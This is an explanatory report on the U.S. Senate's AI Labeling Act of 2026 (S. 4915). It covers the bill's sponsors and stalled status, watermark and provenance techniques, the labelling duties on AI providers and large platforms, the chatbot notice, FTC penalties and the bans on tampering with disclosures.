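# The AI Labeling Act of 2026: Senator Schatz's bill to label AI-generated content and chatbots

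## The bill's introduction, sponsors and progress in Congress

The AI Labeling Act of 2026 (S. 4915) is a U.S. Senate bill that would require labels on realistic images, video and audio made with generative AI. Suppliers of generative AI software would have to attach one label that people can see or hear and another that software can read. Large online platforms would have to tell users when content carries the software-readable label, and anyone who offers an AI chatbot would have to identify it as one.

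Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, introduced the bill with John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. It has not become law, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Schatz has described the bill as simple: "if any digital content is made by AI, it should be labeled." The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) is narrower than that. Apart from the notice on chatbots, it does not cover writing. It covers a picture or recording only if the AI alters the meaning and a reasonable person would believe that no generative AI was involved. A convincing photograph of a flood that never happened would therefore need a label, but a cartoon dragon would not.

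### Introduction and referral

Schatz introduced the bill on Wednesday 24 June 2026, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The committee can hold hearings on the bill, amend it and send it to the full Senate, or it can take no action, as happens with most bills.

The sponsors announced the bill the next day, 25 June, in a press release from Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026). Fifteen organisations, mostly unions, creators' associations and consumer groups, had endorsed it by then. The law firm Mintz, in *AI* (2026), and the trade publication Music Business Worldwide, in *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026), both mistakenly gave 25 June as the date of introduction.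 The Hawaii news site Maui Now reported on the bill on 1 July, in *Schatz introduces AI-generated content transparency bill* (2026), but didn't mention when Schatz had introduced it.

### The 2023 bill

Schatz had introduced an earlier labeling bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (2023), on 27 July 2023 with John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. The Senate also referred that bill, numbered S. 2691, to the Commerce Committee. The two senators publicised it in October, and by late November it had a House companion, H.R. 6466, which is the same bill filed in the other chamber so that both can work on it at once. The House referred its copy to a subcommittee on innovation, data and commerce.

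Neither version became law. As of May 2024, ten months after the Senate bill was introduced, LegiScan's *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (2023), a page on a site that tracks legislation, listed only one action, the bill's referral to committee. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

S. 4915 is procedurally a new bill with a new number, and any progress its predecessor made does not carry over. The idea is not new, however, and the Authors Guild, one of the endorsing groups, thanked the senators in 2026 for "reintroducing" the act. The Republican sponsor has also changed. Curtis is the only Republican on the bill as introduced, and Kennedy is not among the 2026 sponsors. Because senators have to sign on again to each new bill, Kennedy's absence is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

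### Status in December 2026

The bill appears not to have moved since June. *S. 4915 (119th)* (2026), a page on the tracking site PolicySoup, showed it at the committee stage in August 2026, with no hearing, amendment or other committee work linked to it. PolicySoup adds such records as they become available, so their absence suggests but does not prove that no work had taken place. As of early December, the bill has no known hearing, vote, House companion or additional cosponsor. House members have their own labelling proposals, such as the Spot the Fakes Act of July 2026, a separate measure with different rules.

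The current two-year Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill not enacted by then lapses, even if one chamber has passed it. S. 4915 has about four weeks to clear committee, pass the Senate and the House, and be signed by the president. Unless it is added to a larger year-end bill, it will almost certainly expire.

Bills often expire at the end of a Congress, and sponsors often reintroduce them. According to The Fashion Law's running list of AI legislation, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act expired with the previous Congress, and two House members introduced a version of it in January 2026. The act would help copyright owners find out whether AI developers had used their work. If S. 4915 expires, a sponsor would have to reintroduce it in the 120th Congress, and it would go back to the beginning of the legislative process.

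### Prospects in the next Congress

The bill would start from a more favorable position in the next Congress. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. They will hold the Senate 56 to 44, according to *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026).

On 1 December Senate Democrats unanimously elected Schatz majority whip, the second-ranking position after their leader, Chuck Schumer of New York. Maui Now (2026), in *Schatz unanimously elected Majority Whip*, describes the job as gauging support, tracking votes and keeping senators informed about floor business. Warner remains vice chair of the Democratic conference, the body of all Democratic senators. Two of the bill's three sponsors will therefore sit in the group that plans the majority's legislative strategy.

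The change of chair at the Commerce Committee may matter more for this bill than Schatz's promotion to whip. A whip knows how senators plan to vote and has influence with the party leader, but the majority leader largely controls which bills reach the floor, and committee chairs largely control which bills leave committee. Both versions of the bill have stopped in the Commerce Committee, which a Democrat will now run. Even a Democratic chair guarantees little, since the first labelling bill did not advance in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats also held the Senate and Schumer was majority leader.

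Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority prevents a vote by refusing to end debate. If every Democrat and Curtis supported a new labelling bill, it would have 57. It would need three more Republicans, and Kennedy, who sponsored the 2023 bill, is an obvious candidate. A change to the filibuster would remove the problem, but it looks less likely than it did in November. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to adjust the rule, challenged Schumer for the leadership and lost by 38 votes to 12, as Stanton reported.

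President Trump could also veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which in a full Senate means 67 votes, or eleven Republicans on top of a united Democratic side. Trump's record only hints indirectly at what he would do. In June 2026 he signed an executive order that set up voluntary government review of the most advanced AI models before release and, as Mintz noted, expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. That suggests he dislikes mandates on AI developers. But labelling a fake photograph is a much lighter demand than licensing a model, and in an earlier order, from December 2025, he objected to inconsistent labelling rules among the states, which a single federal rule could resolve.

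It is also unclear how much priority Democrats themselves would give labelling. A spokesperson for Schumer told Giella that AI would be "a top priority of the new Democratic majority" and promised comprehensive legislation on the risks to national security, workers and consumers. The statement did not mention labels, though they would fit under the risks to consumers and might pass more easily in a large package than as a separate bill.

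Schatz has made no known public commitment to reintroduce the bill. His statement on becoming whip was about lowering costs for Hawaii's families and bringing federal money to the state. His most visible work on AI in the autumn was about catastrophic risk. Grube (2026) interviewed him for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* just after he, Warner and Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey had tried to force a vote on a bill to create an AI safety board and make developers share new models with the government before releasing them. Schatz has filed a labelling bill in each of the last two Congresses, so he will probably file a third. It is harder to guess whether he would use his new influence to advance it, since catastrophic risk also competes for his attention.

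### Labels, metadata, watermarks and provenance

The bill relies on several techniques that are easy to confuse. An example from the sponsors' announcement can illustrate them all. In May 2023, an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread across social media and, according to the sponsors, caused a dip in the stock market. Suppose the person who made it had used a system with all of these techniques built in.

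A visible label is a notice on the picture, such as the words "AI-generated" in a corner. The equivalent for a sound recording is a spoken notice. The main advantage of a visible label is that viewers can read it without special software, but anyone with a basic editing program can crop it out.

Metadata is information stored in the same file as a picture. Digital photographs usually include some, such as the date and the camera model. The Pentagon file could have included the name of the AI system and the time it produced the image. Viewers would see this information only if the platform read and displayed it. Metadata can also be lost, because a screenshot creates a new file without the original's metadata.

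A watermark here is a pattern that the AI system builds into an image by slightly adjusting the brightness or colour of many pixels. The pattern is too faint for people to notice but regular enough for a matching detector to find. Because it is part of the image, it can survive a screenshot that would lose the metadata. Heavy editing or a deliberate attack may still destroy it, and a detector built for one company's watermark will generally not recognise another's.

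Provenance is a broader term for the record of where the picture came from and how people changed it afterwards. For the Pentagon image, a full record would show which AI system generated it and when, that someone then cropped it, and perhaps that someone else adjusted the colours. Metadata can hold all of this. A watermark usually has room for only a short code, but the code can point to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

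The main industry standard for provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its records are publicly called Content Credentials. When a program creates an image, it records what it did and computes a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint of the image data. It then uses a secret cryptographic key to sign the record and the hash together. An editing program that follows the standard adds its own signed entry. Anyone who later checks the file can test the signatures and recompute the hash, which will not match if somebody has altered the picture without recording the change.

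These signatures make it hard to pass off a false record, but they do little to stop people from deleting the record. A valid signature shows which program or organisation signed the statement and that the file has not changed since, but not whether the statement was honest. Missing credentials do not show whether a file is genuine or fake, since most genuine photographs have none.

The bill requires a software-readable label but does not name C2PA or mandate any one technique. Under the U.S. Senate text, the supplier must "bind or embed" a disclosure in the content, wording broad enough for signed metadata, a watermark or both. The bill leaves the technical standards to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that would enforce the labelling duties, and to a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

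## What AI companies, platforms and chatbot operators would have to do

Most of the bill's duties depend on the definition of "covered AI-generated content", which determines how many pictures and recordings would need a label.

Senator Curtis's office published the bill's full text as it stood just before filing, with blanks for the bill number and committee. The U.S. Senate's official record of the introduced bill shows the same title, length (31 pages) and cited statutes, so the two versions are very likely identical. However, the record would not show a small change in wording, and some of the bill's effects depend on single words.

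### Which content would need a label

Covered AI-generated content must be a digital image, video, sound recording or combination of these that a generative AI system created or substantially modified. It must also pass two tests.

Under the first test, the use of AI must materially alter, add or remove the meaning that a reasonable person would take from the content. Under the second, a reasonable person would have to believe that the content did not come from generative AI. "Reasonable person" is the law's standard term for an imagined member of the public with ordinary sense and attention, so a regulator would not have to find a real viewer whom the content had fooled.

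The test of meaning matters because the bill defines a generative AI system very broadly, including any software that uses AI to create or substantially modify an image, video or sound. Its definition of "AI" comes from a 2018 defence act and covers machine learning generally. Phone cameras have used machine learning for years to sharpen faces and brighten night scenes, so those pictures may well count as AI-modified, even though most people would believe that no generative AI was involved. They escape the labelling duty mainly because such edits don't change what the picture means.

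The test of meaning is simple enough in principle for an edited photograph, because it can be compared with the original, but a picture made entirely by AI has no original. One broad reading is that AI has added all of the picture's meaning, so every such picture passes the test of meaning and only the test of belief remains. A narrower reading would compare the picture with what a camera could have produced. A generated photograph of a bowl of apples in a supermarket leaflet means the same as a real one, so the use of AI has arguably changed nothing. The broad reading fits the word "adds" better and would be easier to apply, but advertisers would have good reason to argue for the narrow one because it would exempt a lot of advertising and stock photography.

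On a literal reading, the bill covers content only if a reasonable person would believe that AI was not involved, so it wouldn't cover a clip that leaves such a person unsure. As people get used to convincing fakes, they may come to regard any striking video as possibly AI-generated, and the bill would then cover less and less.

The drafters may have distinguished between viewers who believe content is genuine and viewers who are unsure. Elsewhere, the U.S. Senate text directs the standards working group to give examples of AI content that needs no label even though it alters meaning and is realistic enough that people "would not necessarily assume" AI was involved. Clips that leave viewers unsure would fit that description. But the drafters may instead have wanted examples of several kinds of content and joined them with the wrong conjunction. A court would probably resist a reading that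 made the law weakest when fakes were most common. The drafters could remove the problem by covering content that a reasonable person *could* take for genuine.

If the test is taken literally, the visible label would also defeat it, because people who read "AI-generated" on a picture will believe that it is. The sensible solution is to judge the content as it would look without the label.

### Five cases

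The fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon is the easiest case because it is an AI-created image that conveys false news of an attack and that an ordinary viewer would take for a photograph. The company whose system made it would have to put a notice in the picture and attach a machine-readable disclosure, the bill's term for a label that software can read. The same applies to the AI images of Donald Trump's arrest that the sponsors also cited.

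A cartoon dragon would probably need no label, although the bill's literal wording could cover one. The test of belief concerns how the picture was made, not whether the scene happened. If the dragon looks like a human illustrator's work, a reasonable person might well believe that no generative AI was involved, and the literal wording would then cover it, at least if AI had added the meaning. The working-group passage contains the word "realistic", which supports leaving cartoons out. But many of the bill's endorsers represent writers, composers and performers, who have an interest in separating human work from machine work whether or not the subject is real.

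The same question applies to AI music on a larger scale. The streaming service Deezer reported in April 2026 that it was receiving about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly 44% of its new uploads, according to Music Business Worldwide. A generated song with an invented singer depicts no event, but it fits the bill's definition more easily than a depiction of a dragon does, because listeners may mistake the synthetic voice for a real person's.

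Suppose someone uses a phone's editing tool to erase a stranger from a holiday photograph. Viewers would take the result for an ordinary snapshot, so whether it needs a label depends on whether the edit changed the picture's meaning. No label is necessary if the picture shows a family on a beach and the stranger was a passer-by. But if the stranger was a politician who later denied having been there, the edit has removed the most significant thing in the picture. The tool performs the same operation in both cases and cannot detect which edits change the meaning. Its maker could argue that erasing one small figure is not a "substantial" modification. The FTC could also write an exception, since the bill lets it exempt trivial content.

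A cloned voice on the telephone is closer to the frauds that the sponsors have in mind. A scammer might use AI to imitate a grandson's voice and call the grandmother to ask for bail money. The call appears to pass both tests, because the voice is digital audio created by AI and the grandmother believes she is hearing a human. The definition does not require a saved file, so it seems to cover a live call, although one could object that a passing stream of sound is not a piece of content.

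The label would have to be audible, perhaps a spoken notice at the start of the call. A machine-readable disclosure would do little to help the grandmother, because her phone company is not a platform for sharing or searching content and would have no duty to read the disclosure and warn her. The spoken notice would be her only protection under the labelling rules, and a scammer would look for a tool that leaves it out.

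The labelling duty doesn't cover an AI-written news article, even if it is false or seems human-written, because "digital content" excludes writing. An AI-generated photograph beside the article could still need a label. So could an AI voice reading the article aloud, if listeners took it for a human presenter. An image generator would probably have to label a picture of a fake newspaper front page, even though the same words on a web page would need no label.

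For text, the bill's working group would only recommend practices, but some of the bill's supporters seem to expect more. In the announcement from Senator Mark Warner's office, Schatz referred to content that people "see and read online", and the Authors Guild's endorsement was about synthetic books and articles.

The company would have to make these judgements when its system produces the file, before anyone knows where the picture will appear or what caption it will carry. No company can have people inspect millions of images a day, so it would need an automatic classifier, or it could label everything. Adding the machine-readable disclosure to everything looks cheap and safe, since the bill does not penalise a true statement that AI made a picture. But customers making a birthday card don't want a visible "AI-generated" label printed across it, so companies would have a commercial reason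 to read the definition narrowly.

### The duties of AI companies

The "provider" of a generative AI system, the bill's term for whoever supplies it, would have to put a visible label in each piece of covered content. The label must be "embedded in the content", so a caption beside a picture on the provider's website would not be enough. It must also be accessible to people with disabilities, as far as that is technically and economically feasible. A blind person would need some way to hear or otherwise detect a notice printed on a photograph. The feasibility limit applies only to accessibility, so it does not excuse a provider from adding the label.

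The label must be "clear and conspicuous", but the bill does not define the phrase. A two-hour video might carry a notice throughout or only for its first three seconds. A podcast might have a one-sentence spoken notice at the start, which would be missing from a clip taken from the middle.

The Senate's 2023 version was much more exact. A video with sound needed both a visual and an audible notice. The visual notice had to stand out by its size, contrast, location and time on screen, and the spoken one had to be loud and slow enough for an ordinary listener. Both had to be unavoidable, and nothing else in the content could contradict them. The new bill doesn't define "clear and conspicuous", but this matters less than it might because the FTC has enforced clear and conspicuous disclosures in advertising for decades. Its guidance on endorsements roughly defines the phrase as hard to miss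 and easy to understand. But advertising practice offers limited help with a single image that thousands of people may copy and crop.

The bill is more specific about the machine-readable disclosure, which must identify the covered content, the AI system and its version, and the date and time when the system created or modified the content. For the Pentagon picture, it would record something like the image generator's name, its version number and a time on a morning in May. The provider would also have to include "any other relevant information", which the working group would help to specify, and follow technical standards that do not yet exist.

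The disclosure does not have to identify the user, so someone who makes political satire, for example, would not have to put their name on it. But the clause does not forbid a company to include the user's name. Any limits on doing so would have to come from other laws and the company's own privacy policy.

People need software to read machine-readable labels, so the bill also requires the provider to make sure that widely available tools can detect its covered content and show the information in the disclosure. The provider must explain how to find and use these tools, and must supply one if none exists. Detection must not impose an "undue financial burden", which seems to allow a modest fee.

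The detection duty is meant to help "a user or covered online platform", but the bill does not define "user". The word could mean someone who uses the image generator, or anyone who comes across the content and wants to check it. The second reading is more useful, because people who use the generator already know where the picture came from. It would help a newspaper's picture desk, for example, since a newspaper is generally not a covered platform and may never have used the system that made the image.

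Finally, the provider must collaborate with platforms to help them meet their own duties. The sponsors' announcement described a requirement for developers and major platforms to work together, but the bill's text puts that duty only on the provider.

The only built-in exemption from the provider's duties is for content that a company makes solely for internal research and development and does not intend to release or use commercially. Film, art and satire have no such exemption. If a studio used an AI company's tool to fill a stadium with a convincing crowd, the tool would apparently have to put a visible notice in the shot. The studio could argue that cinema audiences expect artificial effects, although that is not quite the same as expecting generative AI. An FTC exception for film would be the obvious remedy, but the bill does not require the agency to write one.

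### Who counts as a provider

The lack of a definition of "provider" hardly matters for an online service such as ChatGPT. OpenAI supplies the system, runs it on computers it controls and delivers the finished picture, so it can add both labels before the user sees anything. The missing definition causes difficulty with models that anyone can download and run at home. After publishing such a model, the developer need not have any contact with the pictures people make with it.

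Such a developer could argue that the duties do not apply to it. The exemption for internal research refers to content "produced by a provider", which suggests that a provider is whoever operates the system and generates the output. The person running the downloaded model produces the picture but does not supply the system to anyone. On this reading, neither the developer nor the user would have to label the picture.

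The U.S. Senate text better supports the reading that the bill covers people who publish models for download. A clause on how to comply refers to each person who "makes available" a generative AI system, and publishing a model for download is one way of making it available. The bill also defines "open-source" as software whose code anyone can view, change and distribute, but it uses the term only to describe some members of the working group. If the drafters had wanted to exempt open-source software, they could have added a line to do so.

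If downloadable models do fall under the bill, their developers would have difficulty making labels that users could not remove. A developer could include a small program that stamps a notice on each picture, but a user with some programming skill could delete that program. Training the model to build a watermark into every image would be harder to undo, though a user may be able to weaken the watermark by training the model further. The bill leaves open whether a developer has done its duty if the labels worked on the day of release and somebody else then removed them. Holding the developer responsible in such cases would make releasing these models very risky, but otherwise many unlabelled pictures would circulate without any breach by the developer.

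Many commercial apps license an image model from another company. Because the app is itself software that uses AI to create images, its maker appears to count as a provider, as does the company behind the model. The bill does not divide the labeling work between them. They could agree by contract which of them adds the labels, but that would not necessarily stop the FTC from pursuing the other.

The bill also sets no minimum size for providers, so a student who put a small image generator online would have the same duties as Google unless the FTC made an exception. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reported that California's own disclosure rules would apply to developers and were due to start on 2 August 2026.

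### The duties of platforms

The bill applies to providers of any size, but only to large platforms. A covered online platform is a public-facing website or app that mainly lets people share or search for content. It must also have had at least 10 million unique monthly users in the United States at some point in the past 12 months, or more than $1.5 billion in gross revenue in its last tax year. One very busy month could bring a site under the rules for a year. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search clearly qualify. A newspaper's website, even a large one, generally does not, because readers come mainly for the paper's own articles.

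It is less clear whether the bill covers streaming services, which Music Business Worldwide noted it does not name. Spotify's listeners search a huge catalogue but mostly don't upload recordings for one another. The definition covers "user-to-user sharing or searching of content", and "user-to-user" could describe only the sharing or the searching as well. Searching alone is probably enough, because the listed examples include search engines, and most of what they find is not a message from one user to another. That reading would cover Spotify and might also cover Netflix, which seems further than the drafters meant to go.

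It is also unclear whether the bill covers private messaging. Anyone can install WhatsApp, and its users share many pictures, but the bill's examples (social networks, search engines and content aggregators) are services where people can mostly find content from strangers. The revenue threshold, also loosely drafted, refers to the revenue of the website or app, not of its owner. If regulators counted the owner's whole income, a little-used forum would be a covered platform just because it belonged to a very large company.

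A covered platform would have to clearly and conspicuously identify any covered content on it that has a machine-readable disclosure. A tag beside the post would appear to be enough, since the bill does not require the platform to alter the image. Viewers might then see two notices, one in the image and one next to it. The second is useful because someone who crops out the visible notice may leave a watermark that the platform can still read. A search engine would have to check every image in its results for a disclosure.

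The platform also must not tamper with or remove the machine-readable disclosure, even when content moves to another platform. This could require significant engineering work, because websites often compress uploaded pictures to save space, which can delete metadata. A company might argue that accidental loss is not tampering, but the word "remove" does not imply intent. To be safe, a platform would have to change its compression software, or copy the disclosure and reattach it after compression.

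Platforms would have to let anyone who shares content show its provenance to other users. For an AI image, that means the system, version and time. Users could also add their own information. The clause doesn't restrict the option to AI content, so a news photographer could use it to show where and when a genuine picture was taken. But since the person posting decides whether to show the details, someone trying to deceive people would leave them hidden. Viewers would then see only the platform's flag unless they ran a detection tool themselves.

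The bill also tries to counter the liar's dividend, which is what a bad actor gains by falsely claiming that genuine content is AI-generated. For example, a politician caught on tape taking a bribe might call the recording a deepfake. Platforms would have to make a good-faith effort to counter this by adopting strategies that the FTC recommends, so the duty would have no content until the FTC recommends some. Those strategies might include ways to keep people from putting false AI labels on genuine material, since the working group would advise on that problem.

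Platforms would not have to look for AI content that carries no disclosure, which is the most important limit on their duties. Although the rules would cover content from companies that follow the law, they would miss much of what people make to deceive. If the person who made the Pentagon image had used a system that adds no disclosure, or had lost the disclosure by taking a screenshot, a platform could show the image to millions of people without a flag and still meet its labelling duties.

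The bill's separate rules on tampering partly address this by forbidding some knowing distribution of unlabelled content for profit. A platform that knew the picture was fake and earned money from it might violate them. But because the rules depend on knowledge, they could give a cautious platform a reason not to check. AI detectors make mistakes, so a duty to search for unmarked fakes would lead platforms to flag some genuine photographs, and each wrong flag would help people who want to dismiss real evidence as AI-generated. Limiting the duty to content with a disclosure is defensible, but users could easily take the absence of a flag as a sign that content is genuine.

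### The chatbot notice

The chatbot rule, a single sentence, requires anyone who makes an AI chatbot available to users to include a clear and conspicuous disclosure that identifies it as an AI chatbot. The rule has no size threshold and no exemption for customer service. It also doesn't specify the disclosure's wording or require it to be repeated, so a line at the top of the window might be enough even for someone who talks to the same AI companion every day.

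The bill defines a chatbot as a generative AI system that people can interact with through a conversation-like interface, whether in text, sound or pictures. The definition specifically includes conversational search and systems that post to the public through a direct software connection, so it would cover automated accounts on social media. For example, the operator of an AI account that argued about politics would have to identify it as a chatbot, perhaps on its profile page, but would not have to label its written posts as AI-generated.

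The definition of a chatbot may also have a serious gap. Under the bill, a chatbot must be a generative AI system, meaning one that creates or substantially modifies digital content, and digital content means images, video and audio. A chatbot that produces only text therefore seems to fall outside the definition, and if so, it would not need a notice.

The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since they included "textual" conversation in the definition, along with systems that publicly post "digital content or text". Courts try to avoid readings that make words in a law redundant, and they also consider the law's purpose, which the sponsors described as letting people know when they are interacting with a chatbot. But a company with a text-only product could argue that "textual" is not redundant, because it describes systems that converse in writing but can also make pictures.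 A company facing a fine would certainly also point out that the definition of digital content is explicit.

Several of the best-known assistants can produce images or speech, so they would need a notice on either reading. The doubt mainly affects text-only products, such as some companion apps, customer-service bots on shop websites and automated accounts. With these products, a person might also not realise that they are dealing with a machine.

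The same senators have supported definitions that avoid this problem by not requiring pictures or sound. In April 2026, Schatz and Curtis joined Ted Cruz and Adam Schiff in introducing the U.S. Senate's *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, which would require parental controls and consent for young users. It defines a chatbot as AI that accepts open-ended input, holds a conversation and gives unscripted answers. Warner has co-sponsored the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), whose definition doesn't require pictures or sound either.

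The CHATBOT Act is also more specific about the notice, which would have to state that the chatbot is not a natural person and that its output comes from AI, and would stay on screen until the user dismissed it or left. Unlike the AI Labeling Act, it exempts bots limited to narrow purposes such as customer service. The AI Labeling Act could fix the text-only problem by defining a chatbot as any AI system that simulates conversation.

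### Changes from the 2023 bill

In the U.S. Senate's 2023 version, a generative AI system could produce text, images, video or sound, so text-only chatbots were plainly included. The problem with these chatbots arose when the drafters removed text from the definition of content, which the chatbot definition depends on. The table shows the main differences between the two versions.

| | 2023 bill | 2026 bill |
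|---|---|---|
| Types of content | Images, video, audio, multimedia and text | Images, video and audio |
| Must it seem free of AI? | No; a material change of meaning is enough | Yes, to a reasonable person |
| Who must label | The AI system itself, with further duties on developers and licensees | The "provider", undefined |
| "Clear and conspicuous" | Seven criteria, and the FTC may add more | Undefined |
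| Durability of the label | Permanent or hard to remove, where technically feasible | No direct duty; the working group studies it |
| Control over users | Contracts, certification and loss of access | No such duty; separate ban on some tampering |
| Platforms | No duties, only guidelines and best practices | Flag, preserve and display disclosures; act against the liar's dividend |
| Chatbots | A label on the text they produce | A notice identifying the chatbot |

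The 2023 bill covered much more. It had no test of whether content looked real, so an obvious AI cartoon could have needed a label if the use of AI materially affected its meaning. The new bill spares companies from labelling a lot of harmless material, but it also no longer requires a label on AI-written text. The 2023 bill required chatbots to label their text and, where technically feasible, to make the label hard to remove. The new bill puts the notice on the chatbot instead, so a student who copies its essay into a document doesn't copy the notice with it.

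The 2023 bill placed the main labelling duty on "each generative artificial intelligence system", which was a problem because software cannot pay a fine. The new bill puts the duty on a person or company, though it doesn't make clear which one. But the 2023 bill dealt separately with an entity that "develops" a system and with licensees who obtain it from someone else. If the new bill had kept those categories, it would be much easier to say who is responsible when an app uses another company's model.

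The largest change from the 2023 bill concerns what happens after content leaves the AI company. The 2023 bill relied on contracts. It would have required developers to make users and licensees agree, and certify, that they would not remove labels, and to cut off anyone they had reason to believe had done so. Licensees would have had to impose similar terms on their own users. A company can close an account on a model it runs online, but it can't take back a model that someone has already downloaded, and it will rarely learn that a stranger has cropped a picture on another website.

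The 2026 bill moves much of that work to the platforms. This is probably the better design, since a platform handles the copy people see and can put a flag beside it even after someone has cropped out the original label. But the design depends on the machine-readable disclosure, because a platform doesn't have to flag content without one.

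## Tampering, penalties and technical standards

Labels can work only if AI companies add them and other people leave them in place, and the bill would enforce these two requirements separately. The FTC alone would enforce the duties to label content, flag it and identify chatbots. The US Attorney General, state attorneys general and some companies could sue people who break the tampering rules.

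### FTC enforcement of the labelling duties

The Senate bill treats a breach of its labelling duties as a violation of a rule on unfair or deceptive practices, which allows the FTC to seek a fine the first time a company breaks the law.

The FTC ordinarily can't seek a penalty for a company's first breach of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in general terms. Under the usual procedure, described in an overview by the FTC (2025), the agency first wins an order telling the company to stop and can seek a penalty if the company disobeys. The FTC can also write a rule against a specific practice and seek penalties for a first breach of it, but it must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent and must offer hearings with limited rights of cross-examination. The bill would let the FTC skip these steps and go to federal court over a company's first unlabelled picture.

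The maximum penalty is currently $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (eCFR, 2025) in the online edition of federal regulations. The amount usually rises with inflation each year, but it did not in 2026. In the memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) explained that a government shutdown had left the agencies without the price data they needed.

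The bill doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each unlabelled picture counts, a service that produced a million of them would face a theoretical maximum penalty of about $53 billion. No court would award that much, and the FTC Act requires judges to consider a company's culpability and ability to pay. Still, the threat of such a penalty would help the FTC in settlement talks.

To win a penalty, the FTC would have to show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances imply it knew. A large AI company could hardly claim ignorance of the labelling law, but it could more plausibly say it didn't know that a particular edit changed a picture's meaning enough to need a label, because that test is vague.

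The FTC doesn't have to prove knowledge when it sues to compensate consumers. It can ask for refunds, damages or changes to contracts, but the FTC Act rules out punitive damages and generally sets a three-year time limit.

An FTC case is the only way a deceived person could get money under the bill, which gives individuals no right to sue. If a grandmother sends bail money after hearing her grandson's cloned voice, and the voice tool unlawfully left out the spoken notice, the FTC could seek compensation for her from the company that supplied the tool. But the agency would have to link her loss to the missing notice, and it could decline to take the case. Otherwise she would have to rely on other laws, such as those against fraud, and on somebody finding the scammer.

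The FTC also has no general authority over banks or federal credit unions, and among corporations it can usually act only against those that operate for profit. The bill keeps those limits and doesn't assign enforcement to any other agency. A bank that ran its own customer-service chatbot would have to identify it as a chatbot, but the FTC could not enforce that requirement. The FTC probably couldn't enforce the bill against a nonprofit laboratory that released an image generator either.

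### The bans on tampering

The tampering rules apply to everyone, not just AI companies and large platforms. They forbid adding false information, distributing wrongly labelled content for money, and supplying tools for removing or faking disclosures.

The ban on false information covers anyone who knowingly adds a false disclosure, or other false information about where AI content came from, and who either intends to deceive somebody or is substantially likely to. Writing a camera model and a fake date into the metadata of the AI-generated Pentagon picture would be a clear breach.

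The distribution ban covers anyone who knowingly, and for financial benefit, distributes covered AI content without its required disclosure, or genuine content with an AI disclosure. The distribution must "enable, facilitate, or conceal" the circumvention or falsification of a disclosure, but the distributor need not intend to deceive anyone. A newspaper that reprinted a deepfake stripped of its disclosure in order to debunk it might be at risk, since newspapers make money from what they publish and the bill has no exemption for journalism. A court would probably find that an article exposing a fake conceals nothing, but an explicit exemption would be safer.

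The ban on tools covers people who deliberately make them, import them or offer them to the public. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of these descriptions:

- Its maker designed it mainly to remove or fake disclosures and promotes it for that purpose, with the intent or substantial likelihood of deceiving someone.
- It has little other commercial or expressive use, and somebody promotes it for removing or faking disclosures.
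- The seller, or a partner acting with the seller's knowledge, markets it for removing or faking disclosures with intent to deceive.

Each description depends partly on how a product is advertised. Photoshop can crop out a label, but Adobe doesn't sell it for that purpose. An app sold as a "watermark remover" would be an obvious target, but the bill would be harder to apply to the same app if it were sold as a "photo cleaner".

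### Cropping a label off a fake

The bans appear not to cover the simplest kind of tampering. Suppose someone who wants to cause a panic crops the notice off the Pentagon picture, takes a screenshot to remove the metadata and posts the result without making any money. The ban on false information doesn't apply, because this person only removed information. The distribution ban doesn't apply without a financial benefit, and the ban on tools doesn't apply to someone who just used an ordinary phone.

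A false caption might change that. If the person wrote "I took this from my office window", a prosecutor could argue that the caption is false information about the picture's provenance. The defence would answer that the bill defines "content provenance" as data in a recognised technical format or embedded in the file, and a caption is neither. But the ban's wording differs slightly from the defined term, so either side could win.

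Much would also depend on the meaning of "financial benefit", which the bill doesn't define. The term presumably covers advertising revenue from the post, and it may cover a trader's profit from betting against the stock market before posting. It would be much harder to apply to a volunteer for a political campaign or someone who just enjoys causing trouble.

Other parts of the bill suggest that the drafters thought they had banned removal. The bill exempts researchers who "remove" a disclosure, an exemption they would hardly need if removal were legal for everyone, and it sets damages "per act of circumvention". A court might use these provisions to interpret an unclear phrase, but it would be reluctant to add a whole category of conduct to the bans.

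The bill directly bans only large platforms from removing a disclosure. The drafters may have left everyone else out deliberately, to protect people who innocently crop a picture to fit a screen, but they could have protected those people by banning removal only when someone does it to deceive.

### Exemptions

Anyone may read a disclosure and the information in it. The other exemptions are for libraries, archives, schools, researchers and government bodies.

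Nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions are generally exempt from the bans on false information and distribution, but the exemption never covers supplying tools. A library or archive qualifies only if its collections are open to the public or to outside researchers. An institution that wilfully breaks the rules for commercial advantage, for financial gain or to further a civil wrong faces the ordinary civil remedies. If it does so again, it also loses the exemption.

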